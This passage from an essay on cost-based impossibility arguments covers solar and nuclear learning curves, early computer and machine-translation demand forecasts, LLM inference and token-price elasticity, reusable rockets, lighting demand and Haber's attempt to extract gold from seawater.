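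The models have since improved. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own cost forecasts with about 570 more recent projections, and 85% of the solar projections were still above their central estimate. Much of the remaining gap came from outdated starting costs, and after they corrected these, most projections agreed with their forecasts. A few projections assume less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has.

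The central forecast for solar power in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour if costs keep falling at the historical rate, or $12 to $15 if cost declines depend on output and output growth slows, as it must at some point. These figures leave out storage for nights and cloudy weeks, so solar might be very cheap at noon and still not break even as a city's only supply.

They also argue that China deserves only about 0.05% of the credit for the total fall in solar costs. That figure measures the fall in dollars, nearly all of which happened in the early decades, when panels were extremely expensive. Measured proportionally, as on a learning curve, the five- or sixfold reduction they attribute to China is closer to a fifth of the total.

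### Reactors that got dearer

Nuclear power had many of solar's advantages, including generous government support and decades of rapid growth, but its costs rose in several countries. France is the strongest example, because its state utility built 58 reactors of one general type under a central plan with stable rules. By 2000 they supplied nearly 80% of the country's electricity. Grubler (2009) found in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* that the cost per kilowatt of capacity more than tripled between the first generation of reactors and the last. Average construction time doubled, from 63 months for the first series to 126 for the last. By the end of the 1980s, the utility's debt had reached some 230 billion francs.

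Grubler blames the attempt to save money by building bigger. Each step up in size, from 900 to 1,300 to 1,500 megawatts, made the sites more complicated and brought new technical problems, which cost more than the extra size saved. The last step also replaced a well-tested American design with a new French one. He calls the result "negative learning".

American costs rose even more. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* gives about $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s and nearly $11,000 for some of the plants finished after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It also reports that construction times rose from 40–60 months to 150–200 months.

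Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus thought these two countries gave a misleading picture. In 2016 they published costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, the Breakthrough Institute's summary of their paper, reports much milder cost increases outside the United States and a continuous fall in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs all the reactors. The three concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to get more expensive.

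In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016), Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected that Lovering and her co-authors had used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction, a large expense for a plant that takes ten years to build. They also pointed out that the Korean figures came from the utility and had not been audited. The French figures came from the national auditor, and they argued that its total of €73 billion should have been €106 billion. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip answered in *Apples and oranges* (2017) that their critics had confused the trend in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final bills.

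Some of this dispute is about how to count costs, but the two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Koomey and colleagues approvingly quote the original paper's statement that nuclear power has no single learning rate. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, which uses the same French audit, found that costs rose less than Grubler had estimated, and that they fell among reactors of the same size and type. So French builders did learn, but the designers then changed what they were building.

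China has kept its reactor costs under control, but they have not kept falling with experience. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that overnight costs there had halved by the early 2000s and have been roughly flat since, as the fleet grew to 58 reactors. The paper credits stable regulation, cheap state finance and the replacement of imported parts with domestic ones, some at half the price. A country can replace an import with a domestic part only once, which may be why the fall stopped. A Chinese planner who assumed that reactors would cost about the same in ten years would have been right, while an American planner who assumed this in 1970 would have badly underestimated the cost.

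### What separates fast learners from slow ones

The most obvious difference between solar panels and reactors is size. A gigawatt of nuclear capacity is one reactor, while a gigawatt of solar is about 2.5 million 400-watt panels. Starting from a single panel, manufacturers double their cumulative output 21 times to match the capacity of one reactor. Engineers in a panel factory can also change one step and see the result within weeks, while a reactor builder may wait a decade to find out whether a change helped. Koomey and colleagues contrast making units larger with making more of them, and for nuclear and renewable power, making more units has saved far more money.

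Wind power shows both effects. The cost of the factory-made turbines has fallen about 4% a year since 1980, while the remaining costs, such as foundations, cranes, cabling and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer think that much of the saving on turbines came from making them larger, which also made them harder to install. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, and the cost of installing them has fallen as fast as the cost of the panels. An AI data centre is a similar mixture of mass-produced chips and a building that contractors put up on site.

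If turbine costs keep falling and the other costs stay flat, the flat costs will eventually make up most of the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never to fall much below $35. This floor resembles the ones the solar modellers got wrong, but Baumgärtner and Farmer measured the flat component instead of assuming it, and tested the forecast by withholding recent data. The flat trend might still break. In 2023 the site costs of wind ranged from about $200 to $1,500 per kilowatt between countries. Wages and terrain explain some of that spread, but it is hard to believe that every country already installs turbines as cheaply as possible.

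Raw materials set a firmer limit. Way and colleagues found that coal, oil and gas cost about the same now, after inflation, as they did 140 years ago. Mining methods have improved enormously, but miners use up the easy deposits first, so the improvements go into reaching worse ones. Coal-fired electricity got cheaper for part of the twentieth century as engineers improved the power stations, but this stopped once fuel made up most of the cost. When a product consists mainly of fuel or metal, its makers have little room to lower its cost by improving their methods.

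Estimates for fusion power show how much depends on choosing the right comparison. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026) gives learning rates of 2% to 15% for ordinary nuclear plants, along with some cases of rising cost. For fusion it cites a range of 8% to 20%, which comes from a survey of experts because no commercial fusion plant exists. If the first plant were ten times too expensive, closing the gap would take about 1,300 plants at a 20% learning rate, roughly three times the number of nuclear reactors now operating, and about 200 million plants at 8%. A more careful method is to estimate learning separately for each part of the plant, as *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) does for magnets and lasers, which factories could produce in series. If those parts made up half the cost of the first plant and nothing else got cheaper, learning could not bring a later plant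 below half the original cost.

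## Arguments that assumed a fixed list of uses

An estimator could forecast a technology's cost perfectly and still be wrong about whether it will pay, because the break-even condition also depends on what people do with it. Estimators usually list the tasks people already have, multiply the number of each by its value, and add up the results:

V = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … + nₖvₖ

If the list has k kinds of task, and people have n₁ tasks of the first kind worth v₁ each, and so on, the total benefit of doing them all is V = n₁v₁ + … + nₖvₖ. The fixed list of uses is the assumption that this sum will never gain another term, so even a machine that cost nothing to build or run could not be worth more than V.

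Suppose a computing service costs $50 million to set up and $10 for each question it answers. People have a million questions for it, and each answer is worth $30. The answers are worth $30 million in total, so the service would lose money even if answering questions were free. Then people find 100,000 questions of a new kind, with answers worth $400 each. Total value rises to $70 million and total cost to $61 million. The service now makes a profit, although the number of questions has grown by only a tenth.

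Lowering the price to attract more questions of the old kind would help much less. Anyone who valued an answer at more than the old price of $30 would already have bought it, so each question a price cut attracts is worth at most $30, or $20 more than it costs to answer. Closing the original $30 million gap would take at least 1.5 million of these questions, compared with about 77,000 of the new kind. Price elasticity covers only the old kind, so even a good estimate of it gives no information about new kinds of use.

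### A few computers for a whole country

Writers on failed predictions often quote the computing pioneers Douglas Hartree, a British physicist, and Howard Aiken of Harvard as saying that a handful of computers would be enough for a nation. Both remarks are less well documented than their fame suggests.

The website Aldermary reproduces one version of Hartree's opinion, as recalled by Vivian Bowden, whose job was to sell computers for the manufacturer Ferranti. In Bowden's account, Hartree thought that three machines, then under construction in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do "all the calculations that would ever be needed in this country", and that nobody else would need a computer or be able to afford one. The LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree* gives another version, dated 1950, in which Hartree says that Scotland should perhaps have a fourth. The two versions give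 different numbers, and Bowden's relies on his memory of a conversation.

The reasoning can be reconstructed with simple arithmetic. In 1946 Hartree told the Daily Telegraph that the new machines would make one field of human activity a thousand times faster. If a country's calculations keep 3,000 people busy at desk calculators, three such machines can do all of them. A single machine ten times faster again could do the same work and be idle most of the day. If the list of uses is fixed, each increase in speed therefore reduces the number of machines worth building.

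The calculations Hartree knew best came from physics and war. He had worked on gunnery and the firing of German magnetic mines, and in 1946 he programmed ENIAC, an early American electronic computer, to calculate the flow of compressible gases. But he also saw uses for computers outside physics. Crispin Rope's profile of him in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2009) quotes his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, which mentioned economic, medical and sociological problems that nobody could study because they required too much computing. When the catering firm J. Lyons wanted a machine for its accounts in 1947, Hartree invited its representatives to Cambridge, and the result was LEO, the first computer for business use. If he did make the famous remark, he may have had a fairly long list of uses in mind and overestimated how much of it three machines could handle.

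In 1946 the mathematician Max Newman asked the Royal Society for money to build a computer at Manchester. Charles Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, opposed the grant, arguing that the ACE, which Alan Turing was designing at the laboratory, would be enough for the country. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing*, also report that Turing's employers expected one machine to meet the whole country's needs. Hartree recommended the grant, and Newman got it. The Manchester machine ran in June 1948, two years before the pilot version of the ACE.

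Howard Aiken, who built the Harvard Mark I, a large automatic calculator, during World War II, is credited with saying that six computers would satisfy the entire United States. Today in Science History traces that line only to an epigraph with no citation. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found evidence that Aiken once said one or two would be enough, but he was talking about one special kind of use.

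*Differential Equations and Department Stores* (Cook, 2021) quotes Aiken's 1955 remark that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to have the same basic logic as one for making out a department store's bills, he would call it "the most amazing coincidence". The historian Jack Copeland, whom Cook also quotes, says that Aiken was comparing the complex processing scientists did on small amounts of data with the simple processing businesses did on large amounts. Aiken therefore counted billing among the uses of computers but doubted that one design could serve both kinds of work, and in the 1950s manufacturers did sell separate scientific and business computers.

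That doubt matters for the break-even condition. If every use needs its own design, each must recover its own fixed cost, and many small uses never will. But if one design serves them all, they share a single fixed cost, and even a use too small to justify its own design helps cover it.

Business customers did appear, but slowly. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had built ENIAC, founded a company to sell computers and came close to bankruptcy before Remington Rand bought it in 1950. According to the Centre for Computing History's *J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly*, their first UNIVAC cost nearly a million dollars, and Remington Rand built 46 of them for government and business. The first one delivered to a private company ran a payroll. Clerks already worked out wages, but someone who thought of computing as a branch of mathematics would not have listed payroll as a use. Flamm's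 *Military Roots* describes the early manufacturers as betting on a commercial market that did not yet exist, while the armed forces paid for most of the development.

### Machine translation in 1966

In 1964, after American government agencies had funded machine translation for about a decade, the National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee to advise them on it. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee, known as ALPAC. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, covers the cost of machine translation and the demand for translation.

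Federal agencies paid between $9 and $66 per 1,000 words for human translation, and some translators would work for $6. Researchers at Georgetown University had spent eight years on a machine translation system and still needed people to correct its output. The corrected translations cost more than ordinary human ones and took slightly longer.

Agencies could save money by leaving machine output uncorrected, but readers then lost time. In one test on Russian physics papers, readers of raw machine output were 21% slower and 10% less accurate than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. If the human translation costs D dollars more to produce, and each reader of the machine version loses r dollars' worth of time, the machine is cheaper only when there are fewer than D / r readers. According to Pangeanic's copy of an article by John Hutchins, a historian of machine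 translation, the committee put this crossover point at about 20 readers.

ALPAC then estimated demand for translation. The government spent about $13 million a year, commercial agencies did about $7.5 million of business, and other employers spent perhaps $2 million on their own translators, for a total of roughly $22 million. There was no shortage of translators, since the government's main translation service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee said it was puzzled that anyone would spend large sums on mechanising "a small and already economically depressed industry". On these figures, a perfect translating machine that cost nothing would have saved the country at most $22 million a year.

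Hutchins points out that the committee based that ceiling only on the American government's need to read Russian documents, and ignored other languages and other possible users. One programme that gave translations away had requests for five times what it could supply, which hinted at wider demand, but the committee dismissed this on the ground that demand for almost anything free is insatiable. That is a good reply when translation costs at least $9 per 1,000 words and somebody has to pay, but a poor one if machines might one day translate for almost nothing, because the estimator then needs to know how much translation people want at a price near zero.

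The larger omission was people who had never bought a translation at any price, such as tourists reading menus or shoppers on foreign websites. By 2016 Google's free service was translating more than 100 billion words a day. At 1960s prices, $22 million a year bought between 0.3 and 2.4 billion words, so Google was translating at least 40 times as many words in a day as that money bought in a year. Its users would not have paid $9 per 1,000 words to translate most of this text, and the value of translation has certainly grown far less than the volume.

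The committee was right about the systems it examined. It wrote that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. One program, unable to choose between meanings, printed "earth/land/soil" for a single Russian word. Pierce also recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, partly because it might eventually help translators. But Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and left the public believing that machine translation was hopeless. The committee had found that existing machines were not worth buying for existing uses, and many readers took this as a judgement on machine translation in general.

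### Answering web searches with a language model

In February 2023, a little over two months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft added a language model to its search engine, Bing. Investors and journalists began to ask whether Google could afford to do the same. *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave the most detailed public estimate of the cost.

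"The Inference Cost of Search Disruption" estimated that Google earned 1.61 cents per search query in 2022, based on search revenue of $162.45 billion and about 320,000 queries a second. Existing costs were 1.06 cents per query, which left a profit of 0.55 cents. The article estimated that ChatGPT cost OpenAI 0.36 cents per query in computing. Adding ChatGPT to every Google search would therefore cost $36 billion a year, about two-thirds of the profit, and the servers and networking would cost more than $100 billion to buy.

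Even on these figures, Google would have made a profit of 0.19 cents per search, though much less than before. Patel and Ahmad called the exercise a thought experiment. It assumed no improvement in hardware or software, and they expected Google to use a smaller model, as it was already doing. Others repeated the figure with fewer caveats.

The cost estimates depended on uncertain assumptions about the length of answers. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* criticises the assumption that each query had 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, since that much output is about 1,500 words, far longer than a typical answer. Morgan Stanley assumed 50-word answers to half of Google's queries and estimated a cost of $6 billion a year, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT-Style Search Represents a 10x Cost Increase For Google, Microsoft* (2023). That is about 0.12 cents per query, a third of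 Patel and Ahmad's figure. The same report quotes John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, calling the expense "a couple year problem at worst". In 2024 Google began routinely putting AI-written answers above its ordinary results.

A cheaper answer would have restored Google's margin, but the calculation had another weakness that lower costs could not fix. It counted only the queries that people already typed into Google and valued each one at what advertisers paid for it. That was sensible for a company deciding whether to change its search page. As a measure of whether language models were worth running, it left out all uses other than web search and all customers who would pay directly.

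Some of those customers already existed. A week before Patel and Ahmad published, OpenAI had announced a ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month. Patel and Ahmad assumed 15 responses per user per day, or 450 a month, which would cost $1.62 at 0.36 cents each. A subscriber who asked ten times as much would have cost about $16. Advertisers would have paid a search engine $7.25 for 450 queries, and most of that would have gone to its other costs.

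By 2026 the uses that people pay for look even less like search. Individuals buy monthly subscriptions, and companies pay by the token for models that write and test software, draft documents, analyse data or answer customers' enquiries. A model may work for hours on one programming task. If a programmer's time costs $60 an hour, saving an hour is worth as much as the advertising revenue from about 3,700 searches. Such a task also takes far more computing than a search answer, so this is a comparison of value, not profit, and the revenue may or may not repay what the companies have invested. But it does show that advertising prices were a poor guide in 2023 to what a model's work might be worth.

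### When to expect unlisted uses

Forecasters can't assume that new uses will arrive, because adding unnamed uses to V can make any technology look profitable. Promoters of failed products have always been able to say that customers would find uses for them. ALPAC's remark about free goods is a useful check on this assumption. When millions of people try a free service, that shows they are curious, and perhaps that the service is useful, but not that they would pay enough to cover its cost.

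Looking for work that people already pay for and a new machine could do is a better way to find uses for it than trying to imagine new activities. In 1947 Lyons employed clerks to do an enormous amount of arithmetic. The work was expensive and consisted of operations a computer could perform, so anyone who asked what the clerks did could have added office accounts to the list of uses.

The cost of trying a new use also matters. Turing's central idea was a machine that changes its task when given a different program, so an experiment needs a programmer rather than a new machine. With a language model, it may need only a few sentences of instruction. Millions of people can then look for uses at their own expense, and most of their attempts can fail without much loss. A nuclear reactor doesn't allow this kind of experimentation, because it produces electricity, which its customers can already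 buy elsewhere. A fixed list of uses is therefore a much safer assumption for reactors than for computers.

Payment is the most persuasive evidence of unlisted uses. A forecaster can take an estimate made several years ago and check what share of today's revenue comes from uses it did not list. A large share is a reason to expect more such uses. In 1966 the evidence on translation pointed the other way. Hundreds of translators were looking for work, the committee had found no intelligence agency asking for more money to hire them, and machines could not yet do even the listed job well. The committee had good reason not to count on unlisted uses within a few years, though its figures gave no reason to rule them out permanently.

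The break-even condition also shows how much the unlisted uses would have to be worth. The computing service at the start of this section fell $30 million short, an amount equal to the total value of its known uses. Its backers would therefore have to argue that uses nobody has named will be worth as much as the known ones. The unforeseen uses of computers turned out to be worth many times the known ones, but it takes much more faith to expect a technology to break even when it needs a hundred times the value of its known uses.

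## Arguments that assumed demand would not grow

People often buy far more of something once it gets cheaper, even if they find no new use for it. An estimator who assumes usage will stay at today's level leaves this out, and may conclude that a cheaper product could never earn enough to cover its fixed cost.

### Price elasticity

The price elasticity of demand, written ε here as a positive number, measures how strongly buyers respond to price alone. If ε is the same at every price, then

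Q = k × P^(−ε)

where Q is the quantity, P the price, and k stands for everything else that affects demand, such as buyers' incomes and the quality of the product. Total spending is P × Q, or k × P^(1−ε), so a lower price raises it only if ε is above one.

Suppose a service sells 10 million units a year at $10 each, for $100 million in revenue. Each unit costs $7 to supply, which leaves $30 million a year to cover the fixed cost. Then the unit cost falls by 90%, to 70 cents, and the price falls with it, to $1.

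| Elasticity | Units sold | Total spending | Left for fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (quantity fixed) | 10 million | $10 million | $3 million |
| 0.5 | 32 million | $32 million | $9.5 million |
| 1 | 100 million | $100 million | $30 million |
| 1.5 | 316 million | $316 million | $95 million |

Spending roughly triples if the elasticity of demand is 1.5 and falls to about a third if it is 0.5. Someone who assumed that the quantity sold would stay fixed would expect $3 million towards the fixed cost, which is too low by a factor of three even if the elasticity is 0.5.

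Quantity can also rise because k rises, for example when buyers get richer or the product gets better. Prices usually fall in the same years, so it is hard to tell from sales figures how much of the growth came from lower prices.

### Jevons and British coal

The English economist William Stanley Jevons made the best-known argument about elasticity in *The Coal Question* (1865), before the term existed. He argued that Britain owed its prosperity to cheap coal, and that its coal would become more expensive as its mines went deeper, while other countries still had coal near the surface. He thought more efficient engines would not help, because each improvement of the engine "will only accelerate anew the consumption of coal" (quoted in Fouquet and Pearson, 2012, *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*). He concluded that Britain would probably "contract to her former littleness" (quoted in TelecomLive's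 *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong*).

If a new engine does the same work with half the coal, and coal is the only cost of running it, the price of work halves. People then buy 2^ε times as much work and burn 2^(ε−1) times as much coal, where ε is the price elasticity of demand for work. Coal use rises only if ε is above one. At an elasticity of 0.5, it falls by 29%, rather than the 50% it would fall if demand did not grow. Economists call the lost part of the saving the rebound effect, and when fuel use rises they call the result backfire.

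Backfire is less likely when fuel is only part of the cost. If coal makes up half the cost of running the engine, halving its use makes the work only 25% cheaper, and elasticity has to exceed 2.4 before coal use rises. Most modern estimates fall short of backfire. Fouquet and Pearson review studies that estimate the rebound at 5% to 20% for household lighting in general, but at 50% to 200% for poor households in rural India, where people had been living with very little light. The Breakthrough Institute's *Lighting, Electricity, Steel* reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change accepted in 2014 that the rebound "cannot be ignored", a much weaker claim than Jevons's.

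Jevons was probably right about the steam engines of his own time, but his forecast for Britain was less accurate. To show that growth had to stop, he extended the trend in coal output to 1961 and got about 2,600 million tons a year. Output peaked in 1913 at under 300 million tons, and oil and gas later replaced much of the coal.

### The reusable rocket

Until 2015, every company that put satellites into orbit threw away the rocket's first stage, called the booster, on each flight. The National Academies' *Reusable Booster System* (2012) found that discarded hardware made up about 70% of the recurring cost of a launch, and that reusing a booster 50 to 100 times might save half the cost or more.

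Many in the industry doubted that reusing boosters would save money. A booster that flies back has to keep some fuel for the landing, so it carries less payload, and somebody has to recover and refurbish it. In April 2016, SpaceX landed a Falcon 9 booster on a platform at sea for the first time. A week later, FlightGlobal reported that Tory Bruno, chief executive of SpaceX's rival United Launch Alliance (ULA), estimated it would take ten launches to recoup the cost of building and recovering such a booster. ULA preferred to recover only the engines, which would come down with a heat shield and parachute. Bruno told Aviation Week that this would barely affect the rocket's performance, because it would not have to save fuel to fly back. ULA calculated that its method would save money from the second flight.

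In 2018, Alain Charmeau, then chief executive of ArianeGroup, which builds Europe's Ariane rockets, doubted that there would be enough launches to justify investing in reuse. According to *Ariane chief seems frustrated with SpaceX for driving down launch costs*, he said that this would take about 30 launches a year. If Europe had ten guaranteed launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, he said, "we would build exactly one rocket per year", and he could not tell his teams, "Goodbye, see you next year!"

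These invented numbers illustrate Charmeau's reasoning. A booster factory costs €200 million a year to keep open, plus €10 million for each booster it builds. Recovering and refurbishing a booster costs €5 million per flight.

| Launches a year | Annual cost, new booster every time | Annual cost, ten flights per booster | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €300 million | €260 million | €40 million |
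| 30 | €500 million | €380 million | €120 million |
| 100 | €1,200 million | €800 million | €400 million |

If reuse costs €1 billion to develop, the savings repay it in 25 years at ten launches a year, about eight years at 30, and two and a half years at 100. The booster flies ten times in every case. A company can therefore meet Bruno's condition and still lose money if it has too few launches, which was Charmeau's point.

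SpaceX met both conditions. By August 2025 it had flown one booster 30 times. The relevant figure is the average over all boosters, including those lost, but about two dozen boosters now make about 150 flights a year, so most of them will pass ten flights within two years. SpaceX scheduled its 600th Falcon 9 launch for 14 February 2026, according to Spaceflight Now, and launched its 700th Falcon rocket on 13 September. ULA has developed engine recovery more slowly. In August 2025 NASASpaceflight (2025) reported that ULA had finished a design review and might begin experimental flights in 2026 or 2027.

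### Who bought the launches

SpaceX was its own biggest customer. By 5 September 2026, it had flown 80 missions that year for Starlink, its satellite internet service. These made up roughly 70% to 75% of all Falcon launches, which ran at about three a week.

Charmeau was arguably right about the market. Reuse did not bring a rush of orders from outside customers, partly because SpaceX did not cut their prices much. It advertised a Falcon 9 launch at $62 million in 2016 and about $70 million in 2024, a modest fall after inflation. SpaceX kept most of the saving and used it to launch its own satellites at cost. Charmeau also had no satellite network to launch, and his condition of 30 launches a year was sensible for a company that launched far less often.

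But according to the same figures, SpaceX also made between 35 and 55 Falcon launches a year for other customers, so it would have passed Charmeau's threshold without Starlink. Some of those customers would otherwise have flown with ArianeGroup or ULA, and the American government is a large buyer, so this does not show that the world market grew enough to support several reusable rockets.

Starlink's launches should count as demand too, provided that its subscribers pay enough to cover them. A railway's traffic likewise includes its own coal that it hauls to sell in town. If subscribers did not cover the cost, SpaceX would only have moved its loss from the rocket to the satellites. Millions of people pay for Starlink, and other companies have copied the idea. In June 2026, Spaceflight Now listed a Falcon 9 launch for AST SpaceMobile and an Ariane 6 launch for Amazon's rival internet network,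 with the heaviest payload Arianespace had ever carried.

The argument failed as a forecast that reuse would not pay, but it was defensible as advice to ArianeGroup in 2018. Still, Charmeau treated the number of launches as set by the market, whereas SpaceX had considered what it could launch if launches were cheap.

### Lighting, and how demand saturates

Elasticity can also fall as people get used to having plenty of something. Fouquet and Pearson estimated the price and consumption of artificial light in Britain from 1711 onwards, measuring the light from candles, gas, kerosene and electricity in lumen-hours. Multiplying their price by their consumption per person gives the spending in the last column below, in pounds of the year 2000.

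| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours per person | Spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | £56 |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | £33 |

During the nineteenth century, the price fell about thirtyfold and spending per person rose sevenfold. In the twentieth century, it fell a hundredfold and spending halved, although incomes grew about fivefold.

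Some of the early growth came from rising incomes. To separate the effects of income and price, Fouquet and Pearson fitted a statistical model to every fifty-year period and averaged the results. Price elasticity was about 1.2 until the 1840s, peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s, dropped below one around 1900, and has since stayed between 0.4 and 0.8. They suggest that better light first made it possible to work and socialise in the evening, and that these activities then became ordinary. The estimates are rough, because they left out impossible income results for part of the 1850s and 1860s, and they warn that some of the pattern may come from the method. But the spending column does not depend on the model, and it has the same turning point.

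A forecaster in 1900 would have been badly wrong about spending on light whether they relied on the 1890s elasticity of 1.4 or assumed that people would keep using the same amount. With a hundredfold fall in price, the elasticity implied that spending would rise about sixfold, even without income growth, while constant use implied that it would fall to a hundredth.

### How demand for AI tokens responds to price

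Fortune (2026) reported that the price of the tokens AI companies sell to software developers had dropped by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action". The two figures cover different periods, and neither separates the effect of price from that of better models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, found that cheaper kinds of work often use more tokens, but it did not test whether the low price was the reason.

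*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of price, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers can reach hundreds of models. Several companies there may host the same open model, one whose files anyone can download, at different prices, so comparing them holds the quality of the model constant. Across 32,539 daily observations, the estimated elasticity was 0.55 before allowing for differences between models. It rose to 1.08 when comparing hosts of the same model, and to 1.11 after also allowing for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity. At 1.11, a host that cuts its price by 10% serves about 12% more tokens. Part of this response may come from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send requests to cheaper hosts.

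Most of those extra tokens probably come from other hosts. Suppose ten hosts each serve 100 tokens, and one cuts its price by 10% and gains 12 tokens, ten from its rivals and two from new demand. If all ten hosts cut their prices by 10%, they cannot gain from one another, and each serves about two more tokens. The elasticity for the whole market is then about 0.2, although each host by itself faces one above one. The split between old and new tokens is made up because nobody has measured it, but the market elasticity has to be lower than a single host's. Demirer and colleagues concluded that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. They left open a larger response over several years, as companies find uses for cheap tokens.

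Studies that compare different models have a similar limitation. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) used weekly OpenRouter data on 261 paid model versions and estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 for the typical one. They looked for price changes unrelated to quality but could not find good ones, because developers set a price at launch and seldom change it. If expensive models have strengths that benchmarks miss, the true elasticity is higher. One reason to suspect this is that a seller whose elasticity is below one could raise its price, lose few customers and earn more, so a seller that sets prices sensibly should not have an elasticity that low.

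Lisk (2026) found that customers switch much more readily among open models, or among closed ones, than from one group to the other. Lisk had to assume the total size of the market, as studies of this type usually do, because the data do not include people who buy nothing or buy elsewhere. Such a study can provide a good deal of evidence about switching but very little about whether lower prices bring in new use.

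Launches of new models give some direct evidence on that. Demirer and colleagues tracked the use of leading models for about 20 days on either side of each launch. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, took little use from other models, and total use grew roughly in step with its own. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) had also found that some releases mainly attract new users and others mainly replace competing models. These cases had no comparison group, so a large new customer joining OpenRouter in the same weeks would look like growth caused by the launch.

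Total use has grown far too fast for falling prices to be the main cause. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026. Over the same period the average price paid per token fell by 17% a year, or about 40% in all. Explaining the growth by price alone would take an implausibly high elasticity of about 19. Most of the growth must have come through k. Buyers were getting much better models for their money and using them differently. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports that requests in which a model calls outside software tools rose from almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 to about half by April 2026.

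OpenRouter carries only about 2% of the world's tokens, and its customers are mainly developers who can switch easily, so some of its growth reflects its own popularity. But Zhang and colleagues found that its volume grew no faster than the token volume Google reports. They also estimated that total revenue grew about threefold a year at OpenAI and four and a half times a year at Anthropic.

A cost estimate that holds AI use at today's level is therefore likely to be wrong within months. The assumption that cheaper tokens alone will increase total spending has much weaker support, because measured elasticities are near or below one even when they include switching. If models stopped improving while tokens kept getting cheaper, total spending could fall.

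## Arguments that turned out right

Most of the arguments so far went wrong because something they held constant later changed. A cost-based impossibility argument is much stronger if it rests on a true cost floor. That takes an input that every possible design needs, that nothing can replace, and whose price is already near its minimum. If q is the least of that input any design can use per unit, and p is the lowest price the input can reach, then

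c ≥ q × p

Improvements elsewhere in the design cannot bring the unit cost below q × p.

### Gold from seawater

In 1921 the Allies set Germany's war reparations at 132 billion gold marks, worth about 47,000 tonnes of gold. Fritz Haber, the German chemist who had found a way to turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, hoped to pay them with gold extracted from seawater. He spent years on the project before giving up, according to Time's *Chemistry*.

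Haber's plan to extract gold from seawater was reasonable on the figures he started from. An 1872 analysis had found 65 milligrams of gold per tonne of seawater, and 911Metallurgist's *How much Gold in Sea Water*, a text from about 1969, complains that people still cited that result as authentic. By Haber's day the usual estimates were a few milligrams per tonne. His team analysed thousands of samples, some collected on ocean liners, and found that much of the gold they detected came from their own chemicals and glassware. With cleaner methods the average fell to about 0.004 milligrams per tonne, roughly a thousandth of what he had hoped for.

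Even that was far too high. ECOticias' *Scientists confirm seawater across every ocean contains gold* gives the modern measurement, by Kelly Falkner and John Edmond, as 50 to 150 femtomoles per litre in the Atlantic and the north-east Pacific. A femtomole is 10⁻¹⁵ of a mole, and a mole of gold weighs 197 grams, so 100 femtomoles weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ grams. The water needed for one gram is then

1 / (2 × 10⁻¹¹) = 5 × 10¹⁰ litres

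or 50 million tonnes, enough to fill 20,000 Olympic swimming pools.

| Estimate | Gold per tonne of seawater | Water per gram of gold |
|---|---|---|
| 1872 analysis | 65 mg | 15 tonnes |
| Typical figure before Haber | 5 mg | 200 tonnes |
| Haber, 1927 | 0.004 mg | 250,000 tonnes |
| Falkner and Edmond, 1990 | 0.00001 to 0.00003 mg | 34 to 100 million tonnes |

At the concentration measured in 1990, the whole ocean contains between 13,000 and 40,000 tonnes of gold. Even if Haber had extracted all of it, the gold would not have covered Germany's war reparations.

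Raising 50 million tonnes of seawater by one metre takes about 136,000 kilowatt-hours. At 5 cents each, that costs $6,800, or 45 times the value of the one gram of gold in the water if gold sells for $150 a gram. This excludes the cost of the chemistry. Time reported that the German chemist Ernst Bayer had taken a long step towards extracting gold from seawater by studying how marine animals concentrate metals. But a better absorbent makes it cheaper to capture the gold without reducing the amount of water that has to pass over the absorbent.

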